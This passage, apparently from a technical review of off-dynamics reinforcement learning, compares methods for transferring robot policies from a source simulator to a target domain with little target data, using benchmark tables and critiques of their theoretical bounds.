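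The experiments compared GARAT with GAT and with two methods that train a policy to withstand disturbances. In most tasks, GARAT did as well with a few thousand target transitions as a policy trained on a million. One task used two simulators of the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with the more accurate simulator as the target. GARAT achieved more than 80% of optimal performance with 1,000 target transitions, while GAT reached at most 50% with 10,000. GARAT had no advantage on a hopper with high friction, where most of the methods did well. It also produced a competent gait for an ant in doubled gravity, so an imperfect match to the target can be good enough.

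### How a policy exploits a learned model

The main objection to all of these methods is that policy training tends to exploit the model's errors. Suppose the target data for the cart contain only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. The forward model fits these data well, but for a command of 1 it predicts a movement of 1.3 instead of 0.8. Training maximises return in the altered simulator, where a full command appears to be the fastest way to move, so the policy learns to rely on the command that the model predicts least accurately. A small average error on the recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the finished policy will perform well.

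Desai and colleagues warn that a simulator corrected with real data can create false confidence, because it will still be inaccurate in situations the data doesn't cover. GAT and GARAT can partly remedy this by running the new policy in the target environment, recording what happens and training again. A learner with a fixed file of 5,000 target transitions cannot collect more, so it needs some other protection against these errors.

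### Relabelling recorded actions

GAT and GARAT also need a running simulator to execute the altered actions. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* uses two fixed datasets instead. Its method, selective transition correction (STC), trains an inverse model on the target data and uses it to find the action that would lead from s to s′ in the target. If the simulated cart moved from 0 to 0.8 on a command of 0.8, the corrected transition keeps both positions and changes the command to 1.

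Many rewards include a charge for effort, so a new action may need a new reward. STC trains a reward model r(s, a) on the target data and adjusts the recorded reward in proportion to the change in action:

new reward = r + α × (gradient of the reward model with respect to the action) · (â − a)

The paper sets α to 0.5 and limits the size of the gradient. STC adjusts the recorded reward instead of predicting a new one, so errors in the reward model affect only the adjustment.

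An inverse model outputs an action for any pair of states, even if no target action connects them. STC therefore trains a forward model on the target data too, and uses it to predict s′ from the old action and from the new one. It accepts the correction if

squared error with new action < λ × squared error with old action

and otherwise keeps the original transition. This selection step is STC's protection against a bad inverse model, but it is a fairly weak one. The experiments use a λ of 1 or 5, and at 5 a correction can pass with almost five times the error of the original. Both models also learn from the same 5,000 transitions, so they may be wrong in the same places. The theory doesn't settle whether correction helps, because the paper's bound on the remaining mismatch is the original mismatch plus an error term for the inverse model.

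The case for STC therefore rests on experiments. The main tests used four simulated robots with altered gravity or altered limbs, 5,000 medium-quality target transitions, and source data of three quality levels. The table gives total normalized scores over 24 tasks.

| BOSA | IGDF | DARA | Plain mixing (IQL) | SRPO | OTDF | STC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 661 | 671 | 678 | 681 | 818 | 1,045 |

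STC scored highest on 18 of the 24 tasks. It did poorly on the half cheetah with altered limbs, scoring 19.5 with medium source data, against 24.5 for plain mixing. On the walker in altered gravity with medium-expert source data, it scored 34.9, while SRPO scored 46.4. Some results also varied widely between training runs. On the hopper with altered limbs and expert target data, STC averaged 53.2 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 50.3.

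### Learning the target's dynamics from both datasets

STC can change the action between two recorded states, but it cannot supply states missing from the source data. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against relying only on recorded source data, because penalties and filters concentrate training on transitions that the two domains share. If the best target behaviour depends on transitions that differ, the learner gets little or no experience of it. In a tenth of normal gravity, for example, the fastest gait might be a series of long bounds that the source robot never made. DARC's guarantee does not cover such cases either.

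MOBODY learns a model of the target and uses it to generate new experience. To get by with 5,000 target transitions, it learns most of the model from both datasets together. The idea is that reaching the same next state takes different actions in the two domains, so only the effect of the action needs a separate model:

s′ = T(E(s) + A(E(s), a))

E turns the state into an internal representation, and T turns the result into a next state. Both domains share these two networks, but each has its own action encoder A. For the cart, the source encoder would turn a command of 1 into a movement of 1, and the target encoder would turn it into 0.8. The shared networks would learn how a movement changes the position, so the scarce target data would be needed only to learn the 80% scaling. To improve the shared networks, training also requires T to return the original state when the action encoder's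 output is zero.

MOBODY penalizes uncertainty to discourage the policy from exploiting model errors. It trains seven copies of the model and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the reward of each generated transition. If the copies' predictions for the cart's full command range from 0.7 to 1.3, the penalty lowers the reward for that command. But if all seven wrongly predict 1.3, the penalty is zero and the policy can still exploit the error.

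MOBODY trains the policy on these generated transitions, the target data, and the source data with DARA's reward correction, so it still uses some reward penalties. A further term in the policy's loss keeps it close to the recorded actions, with more weight on actions that have high estimated value in the target domain.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 32 gravity and friction tasks with a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions, all of medium quality. One of the alternatives was MOPO, a general model-based algorithm that learned a single model from the pooled data in these tests.

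| SRPO | BOSA | DARA | MOPO | Plain mixing (IQL) | REAG | MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 648 | 876 | 891 | 893 | 902 | 986 | 1,427 |

LoDADA scored a total of 1,207 on the same tasks in separate experiments. Plain mixing scored almost the same in both sets of experiments, so the two totals are roughly comparable.

MOBODY's lead was largest under severe shifts. On the walker at five times normal gravity, it scored 46.1 and no other method scored above 6. SRPO beat it on several of the milder tasks, scoring 109.2 to MOBODY's 69.5 on the half cheetah at half the normal friction and 67.1 to 33.6 on the hopper at half gravity. These gaps are larger than the slight shortfall that Guo and colleagues describe. MOBODY scored highest on 29 of 40 tasks with restricted joints or altered limbs, some of which used a robot hand.

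The shared representation improved the model's predictions on the walker at half friction, where MOBODY's squared error was 1.25, compared with 2.23 for a model trained on target data alone and 1.96 for one trained on pooled data. On the three other tasks tested, MOBODY was about as accurate as the pooled model. The walker results also illustrate that average error is a poor guide to a policy's performance. The pooled model was more accurate than the target-only model, but its policy scored 41.4, compared with 56.3 for the target-only model's policy and 77.0 for MOBODY's.

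### Generating whole segments with diffusion

A diffusion model learns to recover real examples from copies with random noise added. To generate new data, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DmC's generator is a diffusion model, and *DADiff* (2026) uses one to measure the mismatch.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned to diffusion in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* because their earlier method, MOBODY, predicts one step at a time and starts each prediction from the last, so errors accumulate. If the model puts the cart's motor at 81% instead of 80%, each full command adds an error of 0.01, and after 100 such commands the predicted position is wrong by 1.

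Their method, CEDGE, generates a whole segment of states and actions at once. It trains a diffusion model on source data, then steers the generation towards segments with low "energy":

energy = sum over steps of [log p_source − log p_target − γ^t r + log π_source]

The first two terms are DARC's reward correction with the sign reversed, and CEDGE estimates them with the same pair of classifiers. The reward term favours segments with high returns, and the last term offsets the source policy's bias towards certain actions. In practice, each part has its own weight. CEDGE then discards generated segments that match the target poorly or have low predicted returns, and trains IQL on the remaining segments and the target data.

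On the same 32 tasks, CEDGE scored 1,504 and MOBODY 1,427. CEDGE's whole lead comes from the walker and the hopper, where it generates 32-step segments. On the half cheetah and the ant, where the segments are only four steps long, it scored slightly less than MOBODY (796 against 808). This fits the argument about accumulating errors, although the robots also differ in other ways. When Yang and colleagues used the steered diffusion model to choose actions directly, without training a policy on its output, the total was 909, barely above plain mixing.

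They also trained IQL on different sets of data for the 16 half cheetah and walker tasks, a comparison that most papers in this area leave out. The table gives the total scores.

| Training data | Total score |
|---|---|
| Source and target data with no steering: diffusion segments plus target data | 296 |
| Source data only | 410 |
| Plain mixing | 548 |
| Target data only | 735 |
| CEDGE segments plus target data | 827 |

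Plain mixing is easy to beat when the shift is large enough for the source data to do harm. Simply leaving out the source data gives about two thirds of CEDGE's gain over plain mixing. MOBODY's total on these tasks is 828, so the same caution applies to its gain.

Under mild shifts, training on the source data alone can work best. On three of the half cheetah tasks, IQL trained this way did better than CEDGE. At half gravity, IQL scored 45.0 and CEDGE scored 2.5. CEDGE's final policy never trains on recorded source transitions, so it cannot benefit from them even when they nearly match the target dynamics.

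### How far to extend the model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the source data mainly to decide where to generate experience. Their method, target-aligned coverage expansion (TCE), builds each new transition in stages:

1. Generate a state with a diffusion model trained on the target states and on states from the 20% of source transitions closest to the target data.
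2. Generate the next state with a second diffusion model, trained only on target data.
3. Predict the action with an inverse model, also trained only on target data, and the reward with a model trained on both datasets.

If the cart's target data cover positions 0 to 5 and its source data cover 0 to 10, TCE can generate movements that start from position 6. Whether these movements cover the right distance depends on how well the second model extrapolates.

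The largest test used 36 tasks with altered limbs, at most 5,000 target transitions, and target data of medium, medium-expert or expert quality.

| BOSA | Plain mixing (IQL) | IGDF | DARA | MOBODY | OTDF | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 646 | 798 | 809 | 817 | 988 | 1,274 | 2,065 |

About three quarters of TCE's lead over OTDF comes from the 12 tasks with expert target data. On the half cheetah with medium source data and expert target data, TCE scored 81.7 and OTDF 10.7. OTDF beat TCE on a few walker tasks. It also beat MOBODY overall, so generating data is not always better than filtering it. Kim and colleagues took OTDF's scores from its original paper, where the method had been tuned, and ran MOBODY's published code themselves.

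They also measured how the model's errors change as it generates transitions further from the target data. The value error in the table is how much mistakes in the next state change its estimated value in the target.

| Share of source transitions supplying states | Error in next state | Value error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 1.47 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 2.56 | 55.8 |
| 20% | 0.029 | 3.01 | 57.4 |
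| 50% | 0.046 | 3.71 | 52.1 |
| 90% | 0.052 | 3.85 | 50.9 |

Both errors grow steadily with distance from the target data. A little extra coverage raises the score despite the added error, but beyond 20% the score falls below that of the method with no source states. At the best setting, source states add less than three points. Nearly all of TCE's improvement over plain mixing, which averaged 22.2, therefore comes from other parts of the method, chiefly generating more data from the target transitions and leaving out the recorded source transitions. The order of generation affects the score more than the source states do. When Kim and colleagues generated the action, reward and next state together, the error in the next state rose to 0.159 and the average score fell to 46.5.

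Kim and colleagues adapt the earlier bound on single-step mismatch to training data that mix recorded source transitions with generated ones. The loss it allows depends on the source mismatch and the generation error, each weighted by its share of the data. Recorded transitions are therefore the better choice when the domains differ by less than the model's error. This matches their experiments, where a version of TCE that also included the closest source transitions generally did better than generation alone when the target had half the normal gravity. Generation alone became better as they increased the difference in gravity.

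## Estimating the mismatch from few target samples

A method must measure how badly a source transition fits the target domain before it can penalise, weight or filter that transition. DARC's classifiers estimate the log density ratio, while Xu and colleagues compare the values of next states. Two later methods train a model on target data alone and measure how badly it predicts the next state in a source transition. All of these estimates rely on limited target data, typically between 5,000 and 100,000 transitions.

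### When the classifiers separate the domains perfectly

The cart's motor delivers only 80% of each command in the target, so a command of 1 moves the cart by 1 in the source and by 0.8 in the target. If both movements are normally distributed around these values with the same standard deviation σ, DARC's correction for a source movement of exactly 1 is −0.2²/(2σ²).

| Random variation σ | Exact reward correction |
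|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 |
| 0.01 | −200 |
| 0.001 | −20,000 |

The motor is equally weak in every row, but the correction falls without limit as σ shrinks toward zero, because the two distributions stop overlapping. In a deterministic physics simulator, σ is exactly zero.

When a classifier can separate the source and target datasets perfectly, its output is still finite but means little. The classifier can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain, so the size of its log-odds depends largely on how long it trains. If it gives a transition a 99.9% probability of coming from the source, the log-odds of target versus source are −6.9, and at 99.9999% they are −13.8.

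A shortage of target data causes a similar problem even when the dynamics are random. A network can memorise a few thousand target transitions and label everything else as source data. It will then penalise source transitions that could easily occur in the target domain.

DARC adds random noise to its classifiers' inputs to protect against overfitting. When Eysenbach and colleagues varied the amount of noise on the robot arm with a dead joint, DARC did poorly with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers overfitted, and also with too much, probably because they could no longer detect the difference in dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 in all their experiments without tuning it. In the cart example, that much noise on the next state would shrink the correction to about −0.02. When Lyu, Bai and colleagues later reran DARC on other tasks, a standard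 deviation of 0.1 gave very poor results on almost all of them.

Tests on all four robot tasks also supported keeping the second classifier, which receives only the state and action. Two unconnected classifiers could err in opposite directions, and subtracting one from the other would add their errors. DARC connects the two networks so that their errors partly cancel. It computes the log-odds for the full transition by adding the output of an extra network to the log-odds from the state and action, and uses that output as the correction.

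### A logarithm in the reward or a ratio as a weight

The same classifiers can supply a reward correction or an importance weight. If their estimate of the log ratio is too high by 3, the corrected reward is also too high by 3, but the weight is 20 times too large. In a batch of 256 transitions, a single transition with a weight of 1,000 accounts for 80% of the total weight if the others each have a weight of 1. Capping weights at 100 reduces its share to 28%, and capping them at 10 reduces it to 4%.

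In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the cap matters. They trained soft actor-critic with density-ratio weights on both the actor's and the critic's losses. The robots were a half cheetah and a walker, each with a joint that failed in the source and worked in the target.

With weights clipped to between 0.01 and 100, the weighted learner scored 6,934 on the half cheetah and 3,881 on the walker. Performance fell significantly with a wider interval of 0.001 to 1,000, which made training much more erratic, and with a narrower one of 0.1 to 10, which removed too much information about the shift. An engineer who can't run many trials in the target domain has no obvious way to find the right interval.

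Weighting a whole sequence of steps is harder still, because the weights multiply. Fifty weights of 1.2 give a product of about 9,100. Guo and colleagues tried products over the last 10 and 50 steps in two other weighted methods, but single-step weights did much better.

One of those methods was their own, DARAIL, which trains a new policy to reproduce the states that DARC's policy visits in the source. Its reward is

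(1 − ρ) × d + ρ × r

where r is the source reward, ρ is the density ratio, and d is a reward estimate from a discriminator that compares the two policies' states. The ratio therefore multiplies only the difference between r and d. If r is 1, d is 0.9 and ρ is 100, the result is 10.9, whereas weighting the reward directly would give 100. DARAIL was much less sensitive to the clipping interval. This protection depends on d being close to r, although the discriminator's training doesn't directly aim for that.

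The logarithm of the ratio is more stable than a weight when the ratio is large, but less stable when the ratio is close to zero. A weight near zero just removes the transition from training, while the logarithm becomes a very large penalty. Most mismatched source transitions have ratios close to zero when the dynamics are nearly deterministic.

This may partly explain why weighting, with the middle interval, beat DARC on seven of eight tasks in Guo and colleagues' main experiments. The tasks had either a faulty source robot or 1.5 times normal gravity in the target. On the half cheetah in stronger gravity, the weighted learner scored 3,576 and DARC 653. DARC was also at a disadvantage on the tasks with a faulty source robot, because good target behaviour uses a joint that the source robot can't rely on. Still, the poor results for weighting in DARC's own experiments don't generalise to every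 kind of shift.

### Prediction error in a learned representation

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, do without classifiers. Their method, PAR, trains two encoders on target transitions only. The first, f, turns a state into a list of numbers. The second, g, takes f(s) and an action and predicts the representation of the next state. Training minimises

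[g(f(s), a) − f(s′)]²

while treating f(s′) as a constant. PAR then applies the same encoders to source transitions and subtracts their error from the reward:

r − β × [g(f(s), a) − f(s′)]²

Suppose f leaves the cart's position unchanged. When the cart is at position 0 and receives a command of 1, g predicts 0.8 but the source cart arrives at 1, so the penalty is 0.04β. The penalty is the same if both domains are deterministic, whereas DARC's exact correction would then be infinite.

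However, the penalty has no natural scale. Multiplying every encoded position by 10 would make the penalty 100 times larger, and an encoder that mapped every state to the same point would have no prediction error and therefore no penalty. Lyu and colleagues chose the best of four values of β, from 0.1 to 2, for each task with an online source, and name this manual tuning as a limitation.

PAR's theory excludes the single-point encoder by assuming a one-to-one mapping, in which every pair of state and action has its own representation z. Under this assumption, the paper gives the bound

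target return ≥ source return − √2 γR/(1 − γ)² × (M + H)

M is the average square root of a KL divergence between two distributions of z, one given the source's next state and the other given the target's. H is the average square root of the difference in entropy between the two domains' next states. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front is about 14,000, so this bound is as loose as the earlier ones.

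The proof also wrongly equates a KL divergence with the difference between how much information z contains about the next state in the target domain and how much it contains in the source. Swapping the domains reverses the sign of this difference, but a KL divergence can't be negative, so the two can't be equal in general.

The one-to-one assumption is also doubtful for the damaged robot. Lyu and colleagues argue that two state-action pairs are unlikely to share a representation, because they would need the same dynamics. But any torque sent to a dead joint leads to the same next state, so training pushes the representations of those torques together.

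PAR's experiments are more convincing than its theory. The main tests covered eight tasks with restricted joints or altered limbs, using a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. PAR had the best return on six tasks and was competitive with VGDF, the value-based filter, on the other two. It beat fine-tuning on seven tasks and training only in the target on all eight. Removing the penalty (β = 0) usually lowered the final return, so the penalty contributes to the gain.

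PAR scored highest on 17 of 24 tasks with a fixed source dataset and the same 100,000 target steps. The table compares it with two methods that measure mismatch differently: H2O, which weights by density ratio, and VGDF with behaviour cloning.

| Robot and source data | H2O | VGDF + behaviour cloning | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah without thighs, medium-expert | 1,938 | 2,740 | 10,517 |
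| Ant with short feet, medium | 3,892 | 3,120 | 4,886 |
| Hopper with a big head, medium | 1,451 | 3,060 | 1,450 |
| Walker without right thigh, medium-replay | 4,254 | 2,057 | 1,249 |

PAR won only four of the eight tasks with medium-replay data. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it struggles with very diverse datasets.

Lyu and colleagues recorded both methods' average penalties during training to explain why PAR beat DARC. PAR's began high and settled at a small positive value on every task. DARC's approached zero on some tasks and grew on others, which they take as evidence that its classifiers fail. The growing penalties do suggest a problem, but a penalty near zero can also mean success, because DARC's penalty should vanish once the agent has learned to avoid mismatched transitions, as it did on the robot arm. Nobody calculated the true density ratios, so we can't tell from the curves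 which estimate was more accurate.

### Comparing next states at many noise levels

*DADiff*, from July 2026, replaces PAR's single prediction with a diffusion model of the target's next states. The model receives a state, an action and a next state with noise added, and learns to predict that noise. It trains only on target transitions.

To score a source transition, DADiff adds known noise ε to its next state at K different levels and checks how well the target model recovers it:

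d(s, a, s′) = sum over levels k of w_k × ‖ε − predicted noise at level k‖²

Suppose one noise level multiplies the next state by 0.8 and adds 0.6ε. The source cart arrives at 1 and ε is 0.5, so the noisy position is 1.1. A perfect target model predicts the noise as if the cart had arrived at 0.8, which would contribute 0.64 to the noisy position. The remaining 0.46 would be noise, so the model predicts an ε of about 0.77, and the squared error is about 0.07. If the cart had arrived at 0.8, the prediction would have been exact.

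The weights w_k come from the KL divergence between the source and target versions of each denoising step. They are generally larger at levels with less noise. The printed formula divides by zero at the first level, so an implementation has to skip or cap that term. If the first level has a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and the implementation skips its term, the remaining terms for the deterministic cart add up to about 200, which matches DARC's exact correction for a cart with random variation of 0.01. DADiff therefore keeps the penalty finite in much the same way as DARC's input noise does, and the size of the penalty still depends on the smallest amount of noise.

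DADiff's working formula also shares a limitation with PAR. Both measure how unexpected a next state is in the target, without subtracting how unexpected it is in the source. Suppose a robot's foot slips 0.1 to the left or right with equal probability in both domains. The exact log ratio is zero, but PAR's encoder can predict only the average, so if f leaves positions unchanged, PAR penalises every slip by 0.01β. DADiff's deviation also stays above zero, because its model cannot always infer the direction of the slip from a noisy position.

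The paper tests two ways of using d. One subtracts λd from the source reward. The other keeps a fixed percentage of each source batch, choosing the transitions with the lowest d. In both versions, the critics train on source and target data together.

DADiff's bound has the same factor as PAR's, multiplied by the average square root of the summed KL divergences between denoising steps. The divergence between whole denoising sequences is never smaller than the divergence between the next states they end in, so the bound is no tighter than one based directly on next states. The paper also argues that PAR is a special case, because DADiff's bound becomes PAR's when K = 1 and the single noisy state is treated as PAR's representation z. This argument uses PAR's one-to-one assumption and its faulty equation. It also applies only to the bounds, since a one-step version of d would still not be PAR's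 penalty.

*DADiff* adds noise to the robots' actions to test whether PAR's assumption causes problems in stochastic environments. The table gives average returns over five training runs for PAR and the reward version of DADiff.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Hopper, broken joints: DADiff | Hopper: PAR | Walker, broken right foot: DADiff | Walker: PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,582 | 2,623 | 3,390 | 2,943 |
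| 0.01 | 2,591 | 2,398 | 2,879 | 2,374 |
| 0.02 | 2,516 | 2,329 | 2,812 | 2,826 |
| 0.03 | 2,574 | 2,406 | 3,177 | 1,614 |

On the hopper, PAR lost between 8% and 11% of its return, while DADiff lost at most 3%. The walker results are less clear because PAR lost more than DADiff at the highest noise level (45% against 6%) but less at a noise level of 0.02 (4% against 17%). PAR's returns on the walker also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,072 at a noise level of 0.01. The paper attributes PAR's losses to the one-to-one assumption, but noise also directly raises PAR's prediction error, which could distort the penalty by itself.

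The reward version did better than PAR, DARC and importance weighting on most of sixteen tasks with changes to joints, limbs, friction or gravity. It and the other reward-based methods failed badly on the half cheetah without thighs and the hopper with a big head. The selection version came close to VGDF on those two tasks and on a hopper with altered friction, and VGDF took more than three times as long to train.

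Both versions use the same estimate of mismatch, so how the learner used it mattered a great deal on these tasks. The paper attributes this to selection leaving more low-reward transitions in the training data, which may teach the policy what to avoid. It bases this explanation on the distribution of rewards in two tasks and doesn't test it separately.

### One transition under each measure

Suppose a robot skids on a wide, empty floor and ends up one metre further left in the source than in the target. Its reward depends only on forward speed, so the two next states have nearly the same value, 80 in the source and 79.8 in the target. In both domains, the final position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table assumes perfect estimates and, for PAR, an encoder that leaves positions unchanged.

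| Measure | Result | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact log ratio | −50 | Very large fine |
| Log ratio with classifier noise of 1 on the next state | −0.5 | Small fine |
| Density ratio as a weight | about 2 × 10⁻²² | Transition ignored unless clipping raises its weight |
| PAR's error | 1 | Fine of 0.1 to 2, depending on β |
| DADiff's deviation | about 50 more than for a matching transition | Large fine, or probably discarded |
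| Value difference | 0.2 | Transition probably kept |

Wen and colleagues' contrastive score also measures how well the next state fits the target, so it would probably reject this transition too. Only the value difference identifies the transition as harmless, and this requires a critic that has learned that sideways position doesn't matter.

Now suppose the two next states are a millimetre apart, but in the target the robot catches its foot on an edge and falls. The exact log ratio is −0.00005 and PAR's error is 0.000001, so neither method would discourage the action. The critic values the two states at 80 and 20, a difference of 60, only after it has learned that the robot is about to fall. Early in training, the critic may give both states the same value, and VGDF would then keep the transition.

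### Changing only the estimator

In most published comparisons, the methods differ in several ways. PAR's critics train on source and target data, while DARC's train only on source data, so PAR's advantage may come partly from training on target data. VGDF adds an exploration policy, and H2O adds a penalty on estimated values.

The closest existing test of the estimator alone is the comparison between PAR and the reward version of DADiff, because both subtract a penalty from the source rewards and train soft actor-critic on data from both domains. Without added noise, PAR scored slightly higher on the hopper in the table above, and DADiff scored 447 higher on the walker. The standard deviation between runs on the walker was about 500 for each method, so neither result shows that one estimator is better.

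A decisive experiment would give every estimator the same learner, target transitions and number of tuning runs. It would use each estimate both as a penalty and as a filter, because DADiff's results show that this choice can change the outcome. The simulators should include random variation of a known size, so that researchers can calculate the exact density ratio and train an agent with it. If that agent does well and one trained with DARC's classifiers does badly, the classifiers need more target data or better training. If the agent with the exact ratio also does badly, more target data won't help, because the log ratio is the wrong quantity to penalise.

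## Must the best target policy also work in the source domain?

Even with the exact density ratio, an agent trained with reward correction can only learn behaviours that it can practise in the source domain. Whether these include the best target behaviour depends on which domain is more restricted.

Suppose a walking robot has two gaits. One pushes off from the knee and earns 100 if the knee works and 20 if it doesn't. The other keeps the knee stiff and earns 70 either way.

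| Where the knee is dead | Knee gait in the source | Knee gait in the target | Stiff gait in both | Best for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 100 | 20 | 70 | Stiff gait |
| Source only | 20 | 100 | 70 | Knee gait |

If only the target robot has the dead knee, DARC's penalty makes the knee gait unattractive in practice, and the agent correctly settles on the stiff gait. The agent also settles on the stiff gait if only the source robot has the dead knee, but then it scores 30 points less than it could. No penalty can fix this, because the agent never experiences a knee gait that works.

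### The no-exploit set

DARC's guarantee covers the first case but not the second, because it requires the best target policy to keep its summed KL divergence in the source below ε. Eysenbach and colleagues call the set of policies that meet this condition "no exploit", because these policies gain little from the source's peculiarities. If several policies are tied for best in the target, only one has to belong to the set. The best source policy may still fail in the target.

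Guo and colleagues, who proposed DARAIL, derived a weaker guarantee that doesn't need this condition. The loss it allows also depends on how much the best target policy's runs differ between the two domains and how much DARC's policy differs from that policy at each step, and either difference can be large.

The no-exploit condition and the support condition can each hold without the other. If the source knee responds to only one command in five, the source can still produce every transition that the target can, so the support condition holds. The knee gait still fails in the source, because the knee does not respond to the other four commands. Conversely, a transition missing from the source can be harmless, like the bounce off the half cheetah's wall, because a good policy can run the other way.

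### A dead joint in the target or in the source

Eysenbach and colleagues damaged only the target robot. Guo and colleagues ran some experiments with a damaged source robot and others with a damaged target robot. They simulated the damage by setting one motor command to zero, whatever the policy's output. On the half cheetah, this motor drives the back thigh.

When the damage was in the target domain, DARC earned about the same return in both domains. Its policy learned to send the joint a command near zero, which has the same effect on a working joint as on a broken one.

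When the source had the damaged joint, DARC earned 6,995 on the half cheetah in training but only 4,133 in the target, where the reported optimum is 8,543. Guo and colleagues observe that the policy sends the broken joint an arbitrary command, which is harmless in the source but not in the target, where the joint works. They call this an artifact of the setting and attribute DARC's failure to the violated assumption instead.

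The violated assumption explains why DARC reached 6,995 in training instead of 8,543, but not why the same policy lost another 2,862 in the target. If an engineer deployed that policy with the thigh's command held at zero, the intact robot would move just as the damaged one did in training and earn about 6,995. The arbitrary thigh command therefore accounts for the whole 2,862 loss.

DARC's penalty should have prevented this. When the policy sends a strong command and the thigh doesn't respond, the resulting transition is common in the source and almost impossible in the target, so the exact correction is a large penalty. A command of zero avoids that penalty without reducing the task reward, because the source thigh doesn't respond to the command anyway. The penalty therefore gives the policy an incentive to learn the right command, which the task reward doesn't provide.

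Two features of DARC may have weakened that incentive. The noise on the classifiers' inputs can hide a small difference in one joint's movement, and soft actor-critic's entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying a command that has no effect. When Guo and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 1.5 or 2, the gap between DARC's source and target returns narrowed in most cases, but the target return did not rise.

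### Partial damage and stronger gravity

When a joint of the ant or the walker was permanently frozen in the source, DARC's target return was close to zero and its source return was also much lower. Guo and colleagues therefore froze the joint at random, with a probability of 0.8 at each step in their main tests. The table shows what different freezing probabilities mean for a strong command that the target joint always executes.

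| Freezing probability | Total variation distance | Density ratio when the source joint obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | The source joint never obeys |

The exact KL divergence from source to target is infinite in every row, because the target never produces a frozen joint, so it is the same for an occasional fault as for a permanent one. In practice, though, the freezing probability had a large effect. As it rose on the ant from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8, DARC's performance fell and the gap between its returns in the two domains widened. At 0.8, DARC's return was 5,197 in the source and 4,280 in the target. DARAIL did better than DARC in the target at all three probabilities.

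DARC failed more severely when gravity in the target was 1.5 times normal. On the half cheetah, its return fell from 4,897 in the source to 653 in the target, and on the walker it fell from 4,130 to 257. Gravity affects nearly every transition, so an engineer can't repair the policy by holding one command at zero.

In experiments for *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues similarly found that DARC seems to work mainly when the source is an accurate model of the target in some regions and a bad one in others.

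### Imitating DARC's states

DARAIL is based on the idea that DARC's runs in the source can be worth copying even when its policy fails in the target. It works as follows:

1. Train DARC in the usual way and record 20 of its trajectories in the source.
2. Keep each pair of consecutive states as a demonstration and ignore the actions.
3. Run a new policy in the source, with one step in the target for every 100 source steps. Use both kinds of data to train a pair of domain classifiers, which estimate the density ratio ρ.
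4. Train a discriminator to tell DARC's state pairs from the new policy's. Weight each of the new policy's pairs by ρ, so that the source data stand in for what the policy would do in the target.
5. Train the new policy with soft actor-critic on the mixed reward given earlier, (1 − ρ) × d + ρ × r, where d is high when the discriminator mistakes a state pair for one of DARC's.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

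Copying actions would reproduce DARC's policy, including its arbitrary command to the thigh. On the intact target robot, that command would swing the leg, so the rest of the run would no longer match the demonstration. Copying states instead requires whatever command makes the leg hang as it did in the source.

The policy can learn that command from the reward in step 5. It receives r for a command of zero, where ρ is 1, and d for a strong command that has no effect on the source thigh, where ρ is close to 0. A half cheetah with a return of 7,000 over 1,000 steps receives about 7 per step, while d is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7, when the discriminator can't distinguish the two policies. The correct command therefore receives about ten times as much reward.

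This incentive reverses if r is below d. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a point, rewards are negative and d is never below zero. DARAIL still improved on DARC there, scoring −13.7 against −26.3, so the incentive can't fully explain its success.

### What the remedy achieved

The table compares DARAIL with DARC and with weighted imitation alone, which omits the source reward. In the source domain, the affected joint never worked on the half cheetah and failed 80% of the time on the other two robots.

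| Task | DARC in the source | DARC in the target | Imitation alone | DARAIL | Reported optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, faulty source | 6,995 | 4,133 | 6,402 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant, faulty source | 5,197 | 4,280 | 3,239 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker, faulty source | 3,896 | 2,669 | 2,330 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Half cheetah, 1.5 times gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 2,666 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Walker, 1.5 times gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 525 | 4,409 | 4,254 |

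DARAIL's return in the target domain roughly matched DARC's return in the source domain. On the half cheetah with a faulty source, holding one command at zero should achieve about the same return, though an engineer would have to know which joint was at fault. DARAIL exceeded the reported optimum on both walker tasks, so that optimum can't be the true maximum.

Imitation accounts for only part of the gain. On the ant and the walker with faulty sources, imitation alone did worse than deploying DARC's policy. The gain there came from adding the source reward, which also raised the walker's score in strong gravity from 525 to 4,409. The choice of demonstrations also mattered. When Guo and colleagues had the new policy imitate the best source trajectories instead of DARC's, its return in the target was far below the return of those trajectories in the source.

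The table omits the ant at 1.5 times normal gravity because the paper prints the same three averages for that task and for the ant at half the normal density. On both tasks, DARC scores 2,170 in the source and 1,587 in the target, and DARAIL scores 3,472. At least one set is probably a copying error.

DARAIL needs target data for its imitation stage as well as for DARC, so Guo and colleagues checked whether the extra data explained its lead over DARC alone. They raised DARC's target experience from 20,000 to 50,000 steps, to match DARAIL's, and compared the two.

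| Robot, faulty source | DARC, 20,000 steps | DARC, 50,000 steps | DARAIL, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 4,133 | 4,037 | 7,067 |
| Ant | 4,280 | 4,342 | 4,752 |
| Walker | 2,669 | 2,538 | 4,366 |

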